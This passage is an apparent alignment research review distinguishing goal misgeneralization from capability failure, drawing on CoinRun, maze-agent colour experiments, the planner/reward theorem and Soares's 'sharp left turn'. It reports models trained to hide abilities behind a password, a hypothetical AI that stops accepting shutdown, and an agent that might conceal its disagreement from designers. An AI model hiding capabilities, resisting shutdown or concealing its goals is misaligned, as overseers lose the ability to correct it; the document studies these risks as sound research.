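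In their experiments, the information gained per example fell steadily as the training set grew if the model already had the ability, but rose at first if the model had to learn something new. When they shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, the measure dropped to nearly zero, as it should. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit it.

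The most convincing result comes from an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill such as multiplication before training them on a task that needed it. Learning the task then took about 10 to 100 times less information, and the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting. Because the change came from what the models had already learned, the difference between having an ability and lacking it seems to be in the system itself, even if observers disagree about where to put the boundary.

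The boundary may be fairly sharp for some abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that language models of the same size, differing only in their random starting weights, either solve certain tasks reliably or fail at them completely. Its own experiments trace sudden gains during training to the moment when a model learns which parts of the text to attend to. Most models either have such an ability or lack it, so a partly present feature would be the exception.

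A single example can be enough to bring out an ability because it may select among those a model already has. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows which kind of response the user wants. If a network can already head for either a coin or a wall, a few levels with the coin away from the wall might similarly be enough to select the coin. But success with little tuning doesn't prove that the model had the wrong goal, because a model also learns quickly when it only has to change the format of its answers.

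Failure to bring out an ability is even weaker evidence. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide abilities unless the user gave a password. They report that fine-tuning was the best way to bring out these abilities without the password. Sample answers in the prompt worked fairly well, but steering was ineffective. Anyone who relied on steering would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked these abilities.

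Donoway and colleagues' measure depends on the training method, and they have developed it only for learning from labelled examples. Applying it to the shield-collecting agent or the agent with the false guide would require a version for reinforcement learning. A simpler approach would be to count how many steps an agent needs to correct its behaviour. As in the multiplication experiment, the comparison would be between two agents that differ only in whether they have already learned the skill in question, such as checking whether a guide can be trusted. This would be fairer than comparing each agent with a new network, which would also have to learn how to move and what an apple is, so almost any trained agent would need fewer steps.

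## What the verdict owes to the observer

The amount of retraining that counts as "a little" is one of several choices behind a verdict of goal misgeneralization. An observer also has to decide:

- what the designers wanted;
- which features to describe the agent by, and how finely;
- which goals to consider, and how likely each one is at the start;
- which settings to test the agent in.

Some of these choices are harmless, like choosing between miles and kilometres. Others could lead two people who know everything about an agent's behaviour to opposite verdicts, with no fact to settle their disagreement.

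### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed randomly in each maze, so the agent couldn't rely on position. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it occasionally got stuck in a corner but usually went for the gem (89% of the time, n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

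Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers wanted yellow things, the agent usually did the right thing. If they wanted only yellow lines, the test maze contained nothing they wanted, so neither choice was better. The training reward was the same for all three goals.

Two observers who disagree about whether an agent's choice was a failure can normally ask the designers what they wanted. But the designers may never have considered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In that case their idea of the goal doesn't settle which one the agent should choose, and they have to decide before anyone can call its choice a failure. CoinRun is easier because the designers plainly wanted the agent to get the coin and didn't care about the wall.

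### Colour, shape and the green channel

Saying that the maze agent followed colour over shape describes its behaviour in human categories. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent could find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both.

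In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment with over 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. Shrinking the original images for the network had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours to remove this difference. Most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

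When the line was green, however, many of the agents preferred the line. Someone who saw only the red-line test would say that the agents followed colour, while someone who saw only the green-line test would say that many of them followed shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel, where a green line looks the same as a yellow one but a red line isn't bright at all.

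To check this, they removed the background textures and trained 100 new agents. The strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in the strength of its preference for the gem over a red line, a weaker relationship than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, a pattern that neither "colour" nor "the green channel" fully explains.

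An observer can choose the vocabulary for describing an agent's goal, but some vocabularies predict the agent's choices better than others. If one observer says the agent seeks "yellow" and another says it seeks "bright in the green channel", testing the agent with a green line can show who is right.

There is no such test for how finely to describe a goal, the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raised about the mouse and its cheese. An agent that seeks bright green-channel lines might seek them only in small mazes, or only when the walls are a certain colour. Each test can rule out some of these possibilities, but others will always remain.

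Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it wants something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing around, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" are both reasonable descriptions, and examining the mouse's brain might give no reason to prefer either.

An observer whose vocabulary leaves out a feature can miss a failure completely. If they describe objects only by colour, they cannot say that the agent should have chosen the line. Adding shape to the description later may not help, because "yellow things" may already have become the only natural extension, as in Armstrong's example of the two routes.

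The choice of test objects can also change the kind of failure an observer sees. When the line was blue, some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents lost much of their skill at reaching either object. A trained agent normally needed about 4 steps, and a random one about 96. In another batch of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, one agent did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

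A tester who used red lines might therefore report a wrong goal, while one who used blue lines might report a lost skill. As with the Pong agent, both reports can be true for the settings tested. They conflict only if someone wants a single verdict for the agent, which requires deciding how much weight to give each setting. The best basis for those weights is how often the agent will encounter each setting in use. That frequency is a matter of fact, although it may be unknown at the time of the test.

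### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Choosing which goals to consider is a harder problem, because a goal predicts behaviour only when combined with an assumption about how well the system pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem for people, whose wants a machine might try to infer from their behaviour. Their proof applies to any system with a fixed policy.

They call the policy π and divide it into a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns rewards into policies. A planner and a reward fit the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

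This reflects a real limit, because a planner specifies how a system would pursue any possible reward, and the observer sees it pursue only one. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. Researchers could train a new copy of a network on a different reward, but the copy might not have the same planner.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and they describe three very simple pairs that fit any behaviour:

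- The planner ignores the reward and follows π, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner takes whichever action brings the most immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action brings the least immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Any pair that fits the behaviour generates π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of these three pairs, so they are almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image. If p′ treats each reward as p would treat its opposite, then p′(−R) = p(R) = π. Preferring simpler pairs barely helps to distinguish a person who wants money and is good at getting it from one who wants to be poor and always does the wrong thing.

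Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that a sensible account of a human being is longer than these odd ones because it has to specify hundreds of biases. This could be wrong, since the sensible account might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, but even then its mirror image would be nearly as short. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd pairs, but this doesn't help much because someone can construct new odd pairs that split the complexity between planner and reward.

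### Four accounts of the same run

The theorem makes precise the earlier dispute about whether the CoinRun agent wants the coin. Each row of the table describes an agent that runs past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

| Planner | Goal | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gets what it aims for | Reach the right-hand end | The goal |
| Competent, but always looks for the coin at the right-hand end | Get the coin | The skill |
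| Follows a fixed rule and ignores goals | None | There is no goal to misgeneralize |
| Always does the opposite of what would help | Stay away from the right-hand end | Both |

If we fill in each planner's details to match the agent's policy, all four accounts predict the same moves in every level. Looking for the coin at the right-hand end always worked in training, so the agent's success there doesn't favour the first account over the second.

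To choose between them, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what the system is likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Such assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone.

The agent-device test assumes that an agent makes the best move apart from random slips. This favours the right-hand end over the coin as the agent's goal, because repeatedly running past a coin doesn't look like a random slip. But the assumption also gives every planner with a systematic flaw a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. That matters more than the starting odds between agents and devices, which hardly affected the verdict that the agent on the grid had a wrong goal.

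One could also assume that a trained system's goal is always to get its training reward. The CoinRun agent's goal would then be to reach the coin, but the same reasoning would apply to every other case. The agent that followed a false guide in the sphere game would count as trying to visit the spheres in the right order. Goal misgeneralization would be impossible by definition, so nobody could use this assumption to find out whether it happens.

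Looking inside the system can sometimes help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain the call. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which make her the likely winner, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will win.

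If Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. This works only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. The variables in a neural network don't have names, so a researcher has to work out what each one represents.

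Arghal and colleagues try to do something similar with language models by judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the true state of its surroundings. If a CoinRun network's internal picture of the level showed the coin by the wall when it was in the middle, this would favour the account that the agent wants the coin but looks in the wrong place.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests a way to avoid choosing between capability failure and goal misgeneralization. It considers all the models of the world that an agent might have, given its past behaviour, including how each model assigns reward. It aims to work out which actions the agent might take after a shift, without deciding which model the agent really has. That could be enough for someone who only needs to know whether the agent might do harm.

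### Patterns worth betting on

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a middle position, on which an observer can choose how to describe something and still capture an objective pattern. On this view, goals need not be just stories that observers tell.

One of his examples is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few exceptions, it takes far fewer bits to state the rule and list the exceptions. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description. An observer can't cheat by giving each picture a short name, because naming every possible picture would also take 900 bits. (The same reasoning defeated the goal "follow this route" on the grid, once the observer had to allow for every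 other route.)

By this standard, the gem experiment contains a real pattern. Listing 102 choices between two objects takes 102 bits. If the agent takes the gem 89% of the time, an efficient code needs about half a bit per choice, or about 51 bits in all, plus a few more to state the rule. Someone who bet on the gem at even odds each time would win about 91 bets and lose about 11.

The same test helps to separate useful descriptions of goals from silly ones. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* points out that one can describe a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. This description doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't predict from knowing it is a rock. By contrast, even an operator asks what an agent was trying to do when it books the wrong flight, and *Math for AI safety* argues that describing AI agents by their goals is an increasingly useful way to predict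 them.

A property can depend on the observer's frame of reference and still be objective. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency can't be an objective feature of a system if it depends on the observer's frame of reference. But a car's speed depends on one too, and two people who measure it relative to the road should get the same answer. Dennett makes a similar point with astrology, which gives its followers an elaborate set of patterns. He says that people have got rich by selling those patterns, but that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

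Dennett leaves some choices to the observer. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both could make money from their predictions, and which pattern is better depends on how much effort each prediction takes and how costly mistakes are. Dennett thinks the same can happen when two people interpret someone's beliefs and desires. Their interpretations might be equally reliable overall but disagree about a major decision, and there might be no deeper fact about which one described the person's real beliefs. Even the person's decision might not settle it, because each interpreter expects to be wrong sometimes.

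This is a good defence of the claim that the CoinRun agent reliably moves right, but a much weaker one of the claim that moving right is its goal. The four accounts in the table give the same predictions, so only their length could be a reason to prefer one. The first is a little shorter than the second, which has to add that the agent looks for the coin in the wrong place.

Dennett observes that one can discredit an interpretation by forcing its defenders to make more and more far-fetched excuses. The permeable wall in CoinRun puts some of this pressure on the second account. If the agent wanted the coin and expected it beside the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept going every time. A defender would have to add that the agent expects the coin to be still further to the right, which is an extra excuse but a small one.

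Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. This could separate accounts that predict the same moves, provided the program also has to find the agent's goal and beliefs in the network's workings. A short program that could read off where the agent expects the coin to be would be better evidence for the second account than any number of runs.

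### Which choices threaten the distinction

The verdict depends on a stated goal, but this is harmless because a designer who wanted lines and one who wanted yellow things would agree about what the agent did. It also depends on the test setting, which is harmless for the same reason if the verdict names the setting. Its dependence on the observer's vocabulary is more serious because the vocabulary can hide a failure, but a richer one can correct this as long as the observer goes back to the original training reward.

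The tuning budget and the starting odds affect the boundary between capability failure and goal misgeneralization, and no fact determines the right value for either. Observers can therefore report the amount of tuning and the strength of the evidence instead of giving only a verdict. Cases far from the boundary remain clear under any reasonable choice of values.

The main threat to the verdict is the observer's assumption about the agent's planner. Changing that assumption can change the verdict from a wrong goal to a lost skill even when the agent's behaviour stays the same, and more observation of the same policy can't correct a mistaken assumption. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two.

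This doesn't make the usual reading of CoinRun arbitrary. The agent jumps gaps and dodges enemies all the way to the end, so it is clearly competent at most of the task, and it seems odd to suppose that it fails only at locating the coin. However, training with the coin always in one place might produce exactly that flaw, because nothing in training would have corrected it. Both readings fit everything the agent does now, but they could imply different changes with further experience, since evidence that the coin is elsewhere counts directly against a false expectation but not against a desire to reach the end of the level.

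## Why wrong predictions and wrong goals are corrected differently

A false expectation and an unwanted goal respond differently to evidence. This is the best argument for distinguishing capability failure from goal misgeneralization, even if both occur because learned features are no longer correlated.

Suppose Armstrong's machine for recognizing rubes and bleggs has seen only red cubes that stay dark at night and blue eggs that glow, and then it comes across a red egg. It has to predict whether the egg will glow. "Red things stay dark" and "eggs glow" both fit the training data, but switching off the light shows which rule works here. The machine may also have to decide whether the egg counts as a rube. Switching off the light or cutting the egg open doesn't help with that, because the answer depends on what the supervisor meant.

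Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the same result. For two hypotheses A and B,

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B).

If each rule about glowing is right 95% of the time, seeing the egg glow multiplies the odds in favour of "eggs glow" by 19. But the egg is equally likely to glow whether the supervisor meant "red things" or "cubes", so seeing it glow doesn't change the odds between those two goals, though a new label from the supervisor would.

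A machine can test a prediction against events without anyone's help, but evidence about an intended goal has to come from the people who intended it. The machine can gather that evidence by asking or watching them, since their wishes are facts too. Almost any agent also benefits from accurate predictions, whatever it wants, but it has a reason to correct its goal only if it already cares what its designers wanted.

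A network that has stopped learning corrects neither its wrong predictions nor its wrong goals. If training continues, reward can correct both, but someone has to keep providing a reward that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a few training levels provided such a reward.

### Soares's free parameter

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts from this asymmetry that an advanced AI's skills will at some point begin to work far outside its training, but its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

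Soares argues that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply to whatever is being counted. A system that has learned part of this structure tends to acquire the rest. But the structure doesn't determine what the system uses its thinking for, which Soares calls a "free parameter", and he sees no comparable force pulling that towards what the designers want.

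Soares imagines a company that trains an AI not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let its operators shut it down. Both lessons seem to work in training. He expects the lesson about bad situations to last, because it makes the AI's beliefs more accurate. He expects the lesson about shutdown to fail, because an AI can't pursue its goals once it is switched off.

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and quotes Yudkowsky's earlier version of this point: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Yudkowsky adds that nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong in a wider range of cases.

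Soares's main example is evolution. People who learn about genetic fitness don't start eating in order to increase it, although many are eager to make their beliefs more accurate. One commenter on Soares's post calls this a bizarre example, since humans are far more successful than other apes by any measure of fitness. Byrnes describes similar objections from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, but points out that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. The size of the human population shows that our drives still have much of the effect that evolution selected them for. But the asymmetry depends only on whether learning about fitness makes people pursue it, and population size doesn't show that it does.

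The prediction of a sharp turn is harder to assess. Soares doesn't think an AI answering moral questions well is much evidence against his view, and he admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. But the asymmetry would apply just as much to an agent that improved slowly as to one whose skill jumped suddenly.

### A better map to the wrong place

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) distinguish the two failures by what happens when someone improves the agent. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward for a situation. PlaNet, a real agent of this type, evaluates many sequences of actions by predicting where each would lead and adding up the predicted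 rewards, then uses the totals to refine its plan.

Improving the transition model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where one road leads to what its designers want and the other leads to a proxy. Its transition model correctly identifies the roads 60% of the time. If its reward model favours what the designers want, raising that accuracy to 95% also raises its success rate from 60% to 95%. If its reward model favours the proxy, the designers get what they want only when the agent misidentifies the roads, so the same improvement lowers their success rate from 40% to 5%. Armstrong's odd reward had this effect when the machine learned how common each object was and began to prefer blue ones.

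A repair for one failure can aggravate the other, which is a stronger reason to distinguish them than the fact that they look different. This could also help distinguish the four accounts of the CoinRun agent, which all fit its present behaviour. If the agent's goal is to get the coin but it looks in the wrong place, better information about the coin's location should help it get the coin. If its goal is to go right, that information should make no difference, or should help it avoid the coin if the coin is in the way.

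The results would not always be so clear. In levels with scattered coins, an agent that got better at surviving would run past more coins and hit some by accident, so its score might rise even though its goal was still wrong. The argument is also easiest to apply when the agent has separate models to improve, and Ngo and colleagues treat such agents mainly as a guide to intuition. A single network might contain predictions and goals without any clear division between them, so retraining it to predict better could also change what it pursues. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing networks of that kind plan towards goals at all.

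### Two AIs that seem to want happiness

Soares later argued that the term "goal misgeneralization" conflates two problems that need different solutions, and gave the paper by Ngo and colleagues as an example. He described two AIs that, during training, both seem to be trying to make people happy.

An AI could have a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Once it is powerful enough to bring about the extreme cases, it might keep people isolated and full of opioids and count them as happy. To prevent this, its designers would have to make its concept match ours even in situations that only a very capable AI could create.

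The other AI had a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happened to balance out in training at roughly the behaviour its designers wanted. New abilities and options then upset that balance. Correcting its concept of happiness would achieve nothing, because that concept wasn't guiding its actions. The designers would have to get it to care about happiness.

Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is a poor word for both problems, especially the mixture of goals. Primates had never been guided by a concept of genetic fitness, so they weren't extending one wrongly when they became intelligent and invented condoms. Armstrong's formal definition doesn't separate the two AIs either. A refactoring only has to give the same rewards as before in the training environment, and both AIs could meet that condition.

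Soares's distinction matters because people often dismiss both problems as a "skill issue" that a smarter AI wouldn't have. An AI could understand what we mean by "happy" and still pursue something else. Designers might reward it for making people happy and separately teach it what people mean by happiness, and the AI could end up with two concepts that differ in extreme cases. Soares agrees that a smarter AI would know what we mean, and says that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging everyone doesn't count as making them happy. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly claims that the main obstacle isn't AIs being mistaken about what their supervisors want.

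This is a good answer to the inference that a wrong goal must be a lack of skill because goals and skills both come from learned features. It shows that understanding and motivation can be separate, but not how often they are. If a network used the same internal concept to explain happiness and to choose its actions, improving the explanation might improve the actions too. Whether networks work this way is an empirical question.

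A researcher who had worked on the CoinRun paper objected to Soares's first example. They said that if the reward is for making people happy and the AI does so in a way nobody intended, the AI is doing well on its training objective, so the reward is at fault. They would reserve "misgeneralization" for an AI that does badly on that objective. But they conceded that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution, which their definition requires, is "sketchy". Armstrong doesn't think much depends on this distinction. In his view, the designer has failed in both cases to convey to the AI what they had in mind.

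### Could a scientist sort it out?

Armstrong wrote in 2023 about a CoinRun agent that learned to go for the coin after a person answered a single question. In the comments, Roger Dearnaley argued that dangerous AIs would be able to do something similar for themselves. He said an AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can do science reliably, because it could then improve itself. Doing science requires noticing when a model has splintered, listing the rival hypotheses and finding experiments that distinguish them. If such an AI met a level with the coin somewhere new, it should give "get the coin" and "get to the far right" roughly equal odds, then try each or ask a human, and update. An AI that couldn't do this would be bad at science and so less dangerous, unless it was extraordinarily persuasive or somebody put it in charge of weapons.

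Dearnaley's *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* makes the argument more fully and gives good reasons to think that science requires this skill. In principle, quantum physics is enough to predict chemistry, but exact calculations are too large for all but the simplest molecules. Chemistry, biology and economics each need their own models, and each model works only within limits. A competent scientist has to know roughly where those limits are and be cautious near them. Dearnaley wants an AI to treat its model of human preferences the same way. When it isn't sure that the model still applies, it should assume that its mistakes will probably do harm, and avoid plans that could turn out very badly.

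Noticing an ambiguity is a skill that present systems don't always have. Armstrong gave Anthropic's Claude a puzzle in which a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says this fellow isn't human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was human. It mentioned the story in which Diogenes mocks Plato's definition of man with a plucked chicken, but didn't consider that the fellow might be a chicken. This was one deliberately misleading prompt, so it shows only that the mistake is possible.

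To resolve the ambiguity in its designers' favour, an AI must be able to work out what they meant and also have the goal of doing it. An AI whose goal is to go right could investigate whether its designers meant the coin, conclude that they did, and keep going right. It might even use what it had learned to hide the disagreement from them.

Trying each goal has a similar weakness. The new levels in Armstrong's version of CoinRun gave the agent no information about reward, so reaching both the coin and the wall would not have helped it learn which one the designers wanted. Asking a person would work, but only if the agent had some reason to act on the answer.

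Dearnaley supplies that reason by assumption. His argument covers only "value learners", AIs that try to find out what people prefer and act on it. He predicts doom if someone builds an AI that can do science but has a fixed goal written by humans. So his reply works for an AI that already has the right motive, but it doesn't explain how to give an AI that motive.

The form of an agent's goal can change how its mistakes are corrected. If the goal is "reach the wall", learning that its designers wanted the coin gives the agent no reason to change course. If the goal is "do what the designers want" and the agent heads for the wall because it thinks that is what they want, learning about the coin corrects it. The second agent's error is a wrong prediction about what its designers want. An observer applying the usual definition would still call the run goal misgeneralization, because the agent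 competently pursued something its designers didn't intend. Classifying a failure by how it looks can therefore give a different result from classifying it by how it can be corrected.

A value learner's concept of "what people want" could itself splinter, for example if the AI could change people to want something easier to provide. One commenter on Soares's post proposes that an AI infer its user's preferences only from what the user did before the AI existed, since it can't alter the past. This would remove one way to cheat, but the AI would presumably ignore people who later changed their minds for good reasons.

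### Knowing the best course and following it

Armstrong takes the same view of motivation in his latest work, *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, posted on 31 August 2026. He distinguishes an AI that knows what course humans would consider best from one that follows it. He argues that an AI's ability to extend human values is of no use to us if the AI keeps it "inside its own mind" and doesn't build it into its goals.

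He separates two tasks that an AI faces when its model of the world splinters. In empirical generalization, it must find new features that let it keep influencing the world effectively. In value generalization, it must also convert its old reward into one stated in the new features. An agent in a boat race might discover by exploring that it can score the most points by spinning in circles forever, but it would need value generalization to recognize that nobody wanted this.

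Armstrong thinks generalizing values is strictly harder than generalizing empirical concepts, because an AI can drop an empirical concept that no longer helps it predict anything. Scientists refined the concept of heat and abandoned vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force. But an AI that is supposed to prevent human suffering can't abandon the concept of suffering just because atoms are easier to calculate with. With unlimited observation and computing power, it could in principle learn every empirical fact, but it would still face moral choices that the observations didn't settle.

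Armstrong also claims that learning to extend human values would make an AI more capable, but that the reverse is mostly untrue. To extend "smiling" into "true happiness", an AI has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people say about their feelings. It also has to learn how each of these can be changed, since a sign of happiness that suddenly becomes very easy to produce is probably a bad proxy. This knowledge would help it with other tasks, but getting better at those tasks would not by itself give an AI human values. He concludes that his own research would probably make AIs more capable, which he regards as a danger.

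This significantly qualifies his 2023 remark that many alignment problems merge into each other. He still groups most failures to give an AI the right goal under one heading, but he now explicitly separates them from failures to model the world. If he is right, the two kinds of failure can both arise from splintering and still remain distinct.

His account also shows how much they overlap. The same methods that extend a final goal could extend any intermediate goal, so he doubts that anyone could build a system that generalized only values. They differ in what counts as a correct extension and in whether the system acts on it.

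It is less clear how he would make an AI act on the values it had extended. In the comments on *Value generalisation 2*, a reader asked how anyone could verify that the AI's actions met its moral goals. The reply was "By construction and by design." A good theory and a good algorithm would let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that the AI extended human values at least as well as any human. The AI would then use those values, but this last step is the one in dispute. It would be easy in a system with a separate place for its goals, like the reward model in PlaNet, but a single trained network has no such place for designers to put them.

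### Where the difference narrows

Some wrong predictions are almost as hard to correct as wrong goals. The commenter on Soares's post who would infer preferences only from a user's past behaviour also contrasts the two, noting that reality can refute a false model of the world without extra effort from the designers. But the commenter adds that a false model may be wrong in only a few special places, where its mistakes are rare but very harmful. An AI that overestimated the strength of a dam could make accurate predictions through years of ordinary weather, then be corrected only by a flood that also destroyed the town.

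Tests are also slow or absent across whole subjects. Byrnes points out that mathematicians made progress for centuries without computers to check their proofs, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. He thinks this kind of judgement is essential in military strategy, law and moral philosophy too. If reflection can correct mathematical mistakes without new observations, perhaps it can also correct values.

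One of Soares's critics suspects that learning systems converge strongly on similar ways of weighing one value against another, because any system with many partly conflicting values has to negotiate between them. The critic sees this process as very similar to human moral philosophy, but admits they have yet to make the case properly. Even if they are right about the process, two systems could follow it from different starting values and reach different conclusions, and those starting values might not include human welfare.

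Other critics think good goals may extend further than skills. Byrnes summarizes an argument from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope that it is generally easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. An AI that learned such preferences would have guidance about actions well beyond its current abilities.

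Byrnes replies that the AI would also have to stay motivated by those preferences as it invented new options. He imagines a demigod who designs early humans to have many descendants, so she gives them a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. She returns after 100,000 years to find them eating ice cream and exploring video games indoors. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they expect different amounts of supervision. That seems right, because the asymmetry is much less dangerous while people watch the AI closely and can keep telling it what they want, which it can't learn from events alone.

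Language models have made that information easier to supply. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they prefer, which was impossible ten years ago. Today's models also carry out many of the instructions they understand, so training can evidently connect understanding with action. This is evidence against the view that models usually fail to act on what they understand. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, since the CoinRun agent also did what its designers wanted in every training level.

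The contrast between wrong predictions and wrong goals is least clear when human concepts are themselves unsettled. An empirical concept can split into several without evidence that any one of them should replace it, as Armstrong said of temperature on the AXRP podcast. This does little harm to prediction, because a scientist can keep both the physical quantity and the feeling of warmth and use each where it works. But a goal such as "keep the room at a good temperature" may require choosing between them.

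Asking people what they want can't settle the choice if they have no view yet. Armstrong's examples include imperfect copies of human minds in computers, and minds that are part human and part machine. People would have to decide how far "human suffering" applies to such minds, and the way an AI described the case could affect their decision. We would not want the AI to pressure us into an answer, but it is hard to say in advance what counts as pressure. "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" sounds like coercion, but we would want an AI to say it if it were true and there was no time. We would not want the AI to have arranged the emergency, or to have let it develop when it could have stepped in earlier. Even an AI whose goal was to do what people meant would need a standard for which ways of asking them were fair, and people may not have settled that either.

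## Finding where candidate goals disagree, in behaviour and inside the network

A question about what the designers meant is useful only if it concerns a situation where the candidate goals conflict. If CoinRun's designers were asked whether an agent touching a coin beside the end wall deserves a reward, they would say yes, but that answer fits both "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end".

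Armstrong's idea of splintering suggests how to find better questions. A researcher lists several extensions that fit the training data, then looks for situations where they differ. The researcher can then run the system in those situations to see which extension it follows, and ask the designers which one they intended.

In Pong, "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent's paddle" both fit training, but they lead to different behaviour when the opponent stands still. Freezing the opponent is therefore a good test whether a bad result would count as a lost skill or a wrong goal, and the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand which to expect. The hard part is listing the candidate goals, because training gives no reason to look beyond the first one that fits.

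### One question about a coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this approach in *CoinRun* with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed randomly. For comparison, they ran a program that only moved and jumped to the right.

The ACE agent trained on the same kind of levels and then explored 50 of the new ones, mostly by moving right. It received no reward there, but it saved the images it saw in the first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

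A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidates. For a second agent, a person would look at two images, each typical of a high score on one candidate, and pick the one that showed what the designers wanted, giving a single bit of information. This second agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above always going right |
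|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Pursues both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Pursues the chosen candidate | 71.70% | 16.20 |

With this choice, the ACE agent outperformed a program that ignores the coin by more than four times the standard agent's small margin. In one level, the standard agent jumped over the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

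This is close to the quick-tuning test Shah and colleagues proposed. The extra 100,000 steps are 0.05% of the 200 million the standard agent took, which suggests the agent already had most of the skill it needed. But that figure leaves out the work of finding the two candidates. Some of the gain may also come from practice in the new levels, which the standard agent never had. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same practice while rewarding it for getting to the right-hand end.

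Another level shows why it can be a mistake to classify the failure first. The coin lay at an edge with monsters behind it. The standard agent stayed on the left and never approached the monsters, which would count as a capability failure because it got stuck. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, and because the coin was its only goal, it did not need to get past the monsters. A tester who went by appearances might have tried to teach the standard agent to deal with monsters, even though an agent pursuing the coin would not need to.

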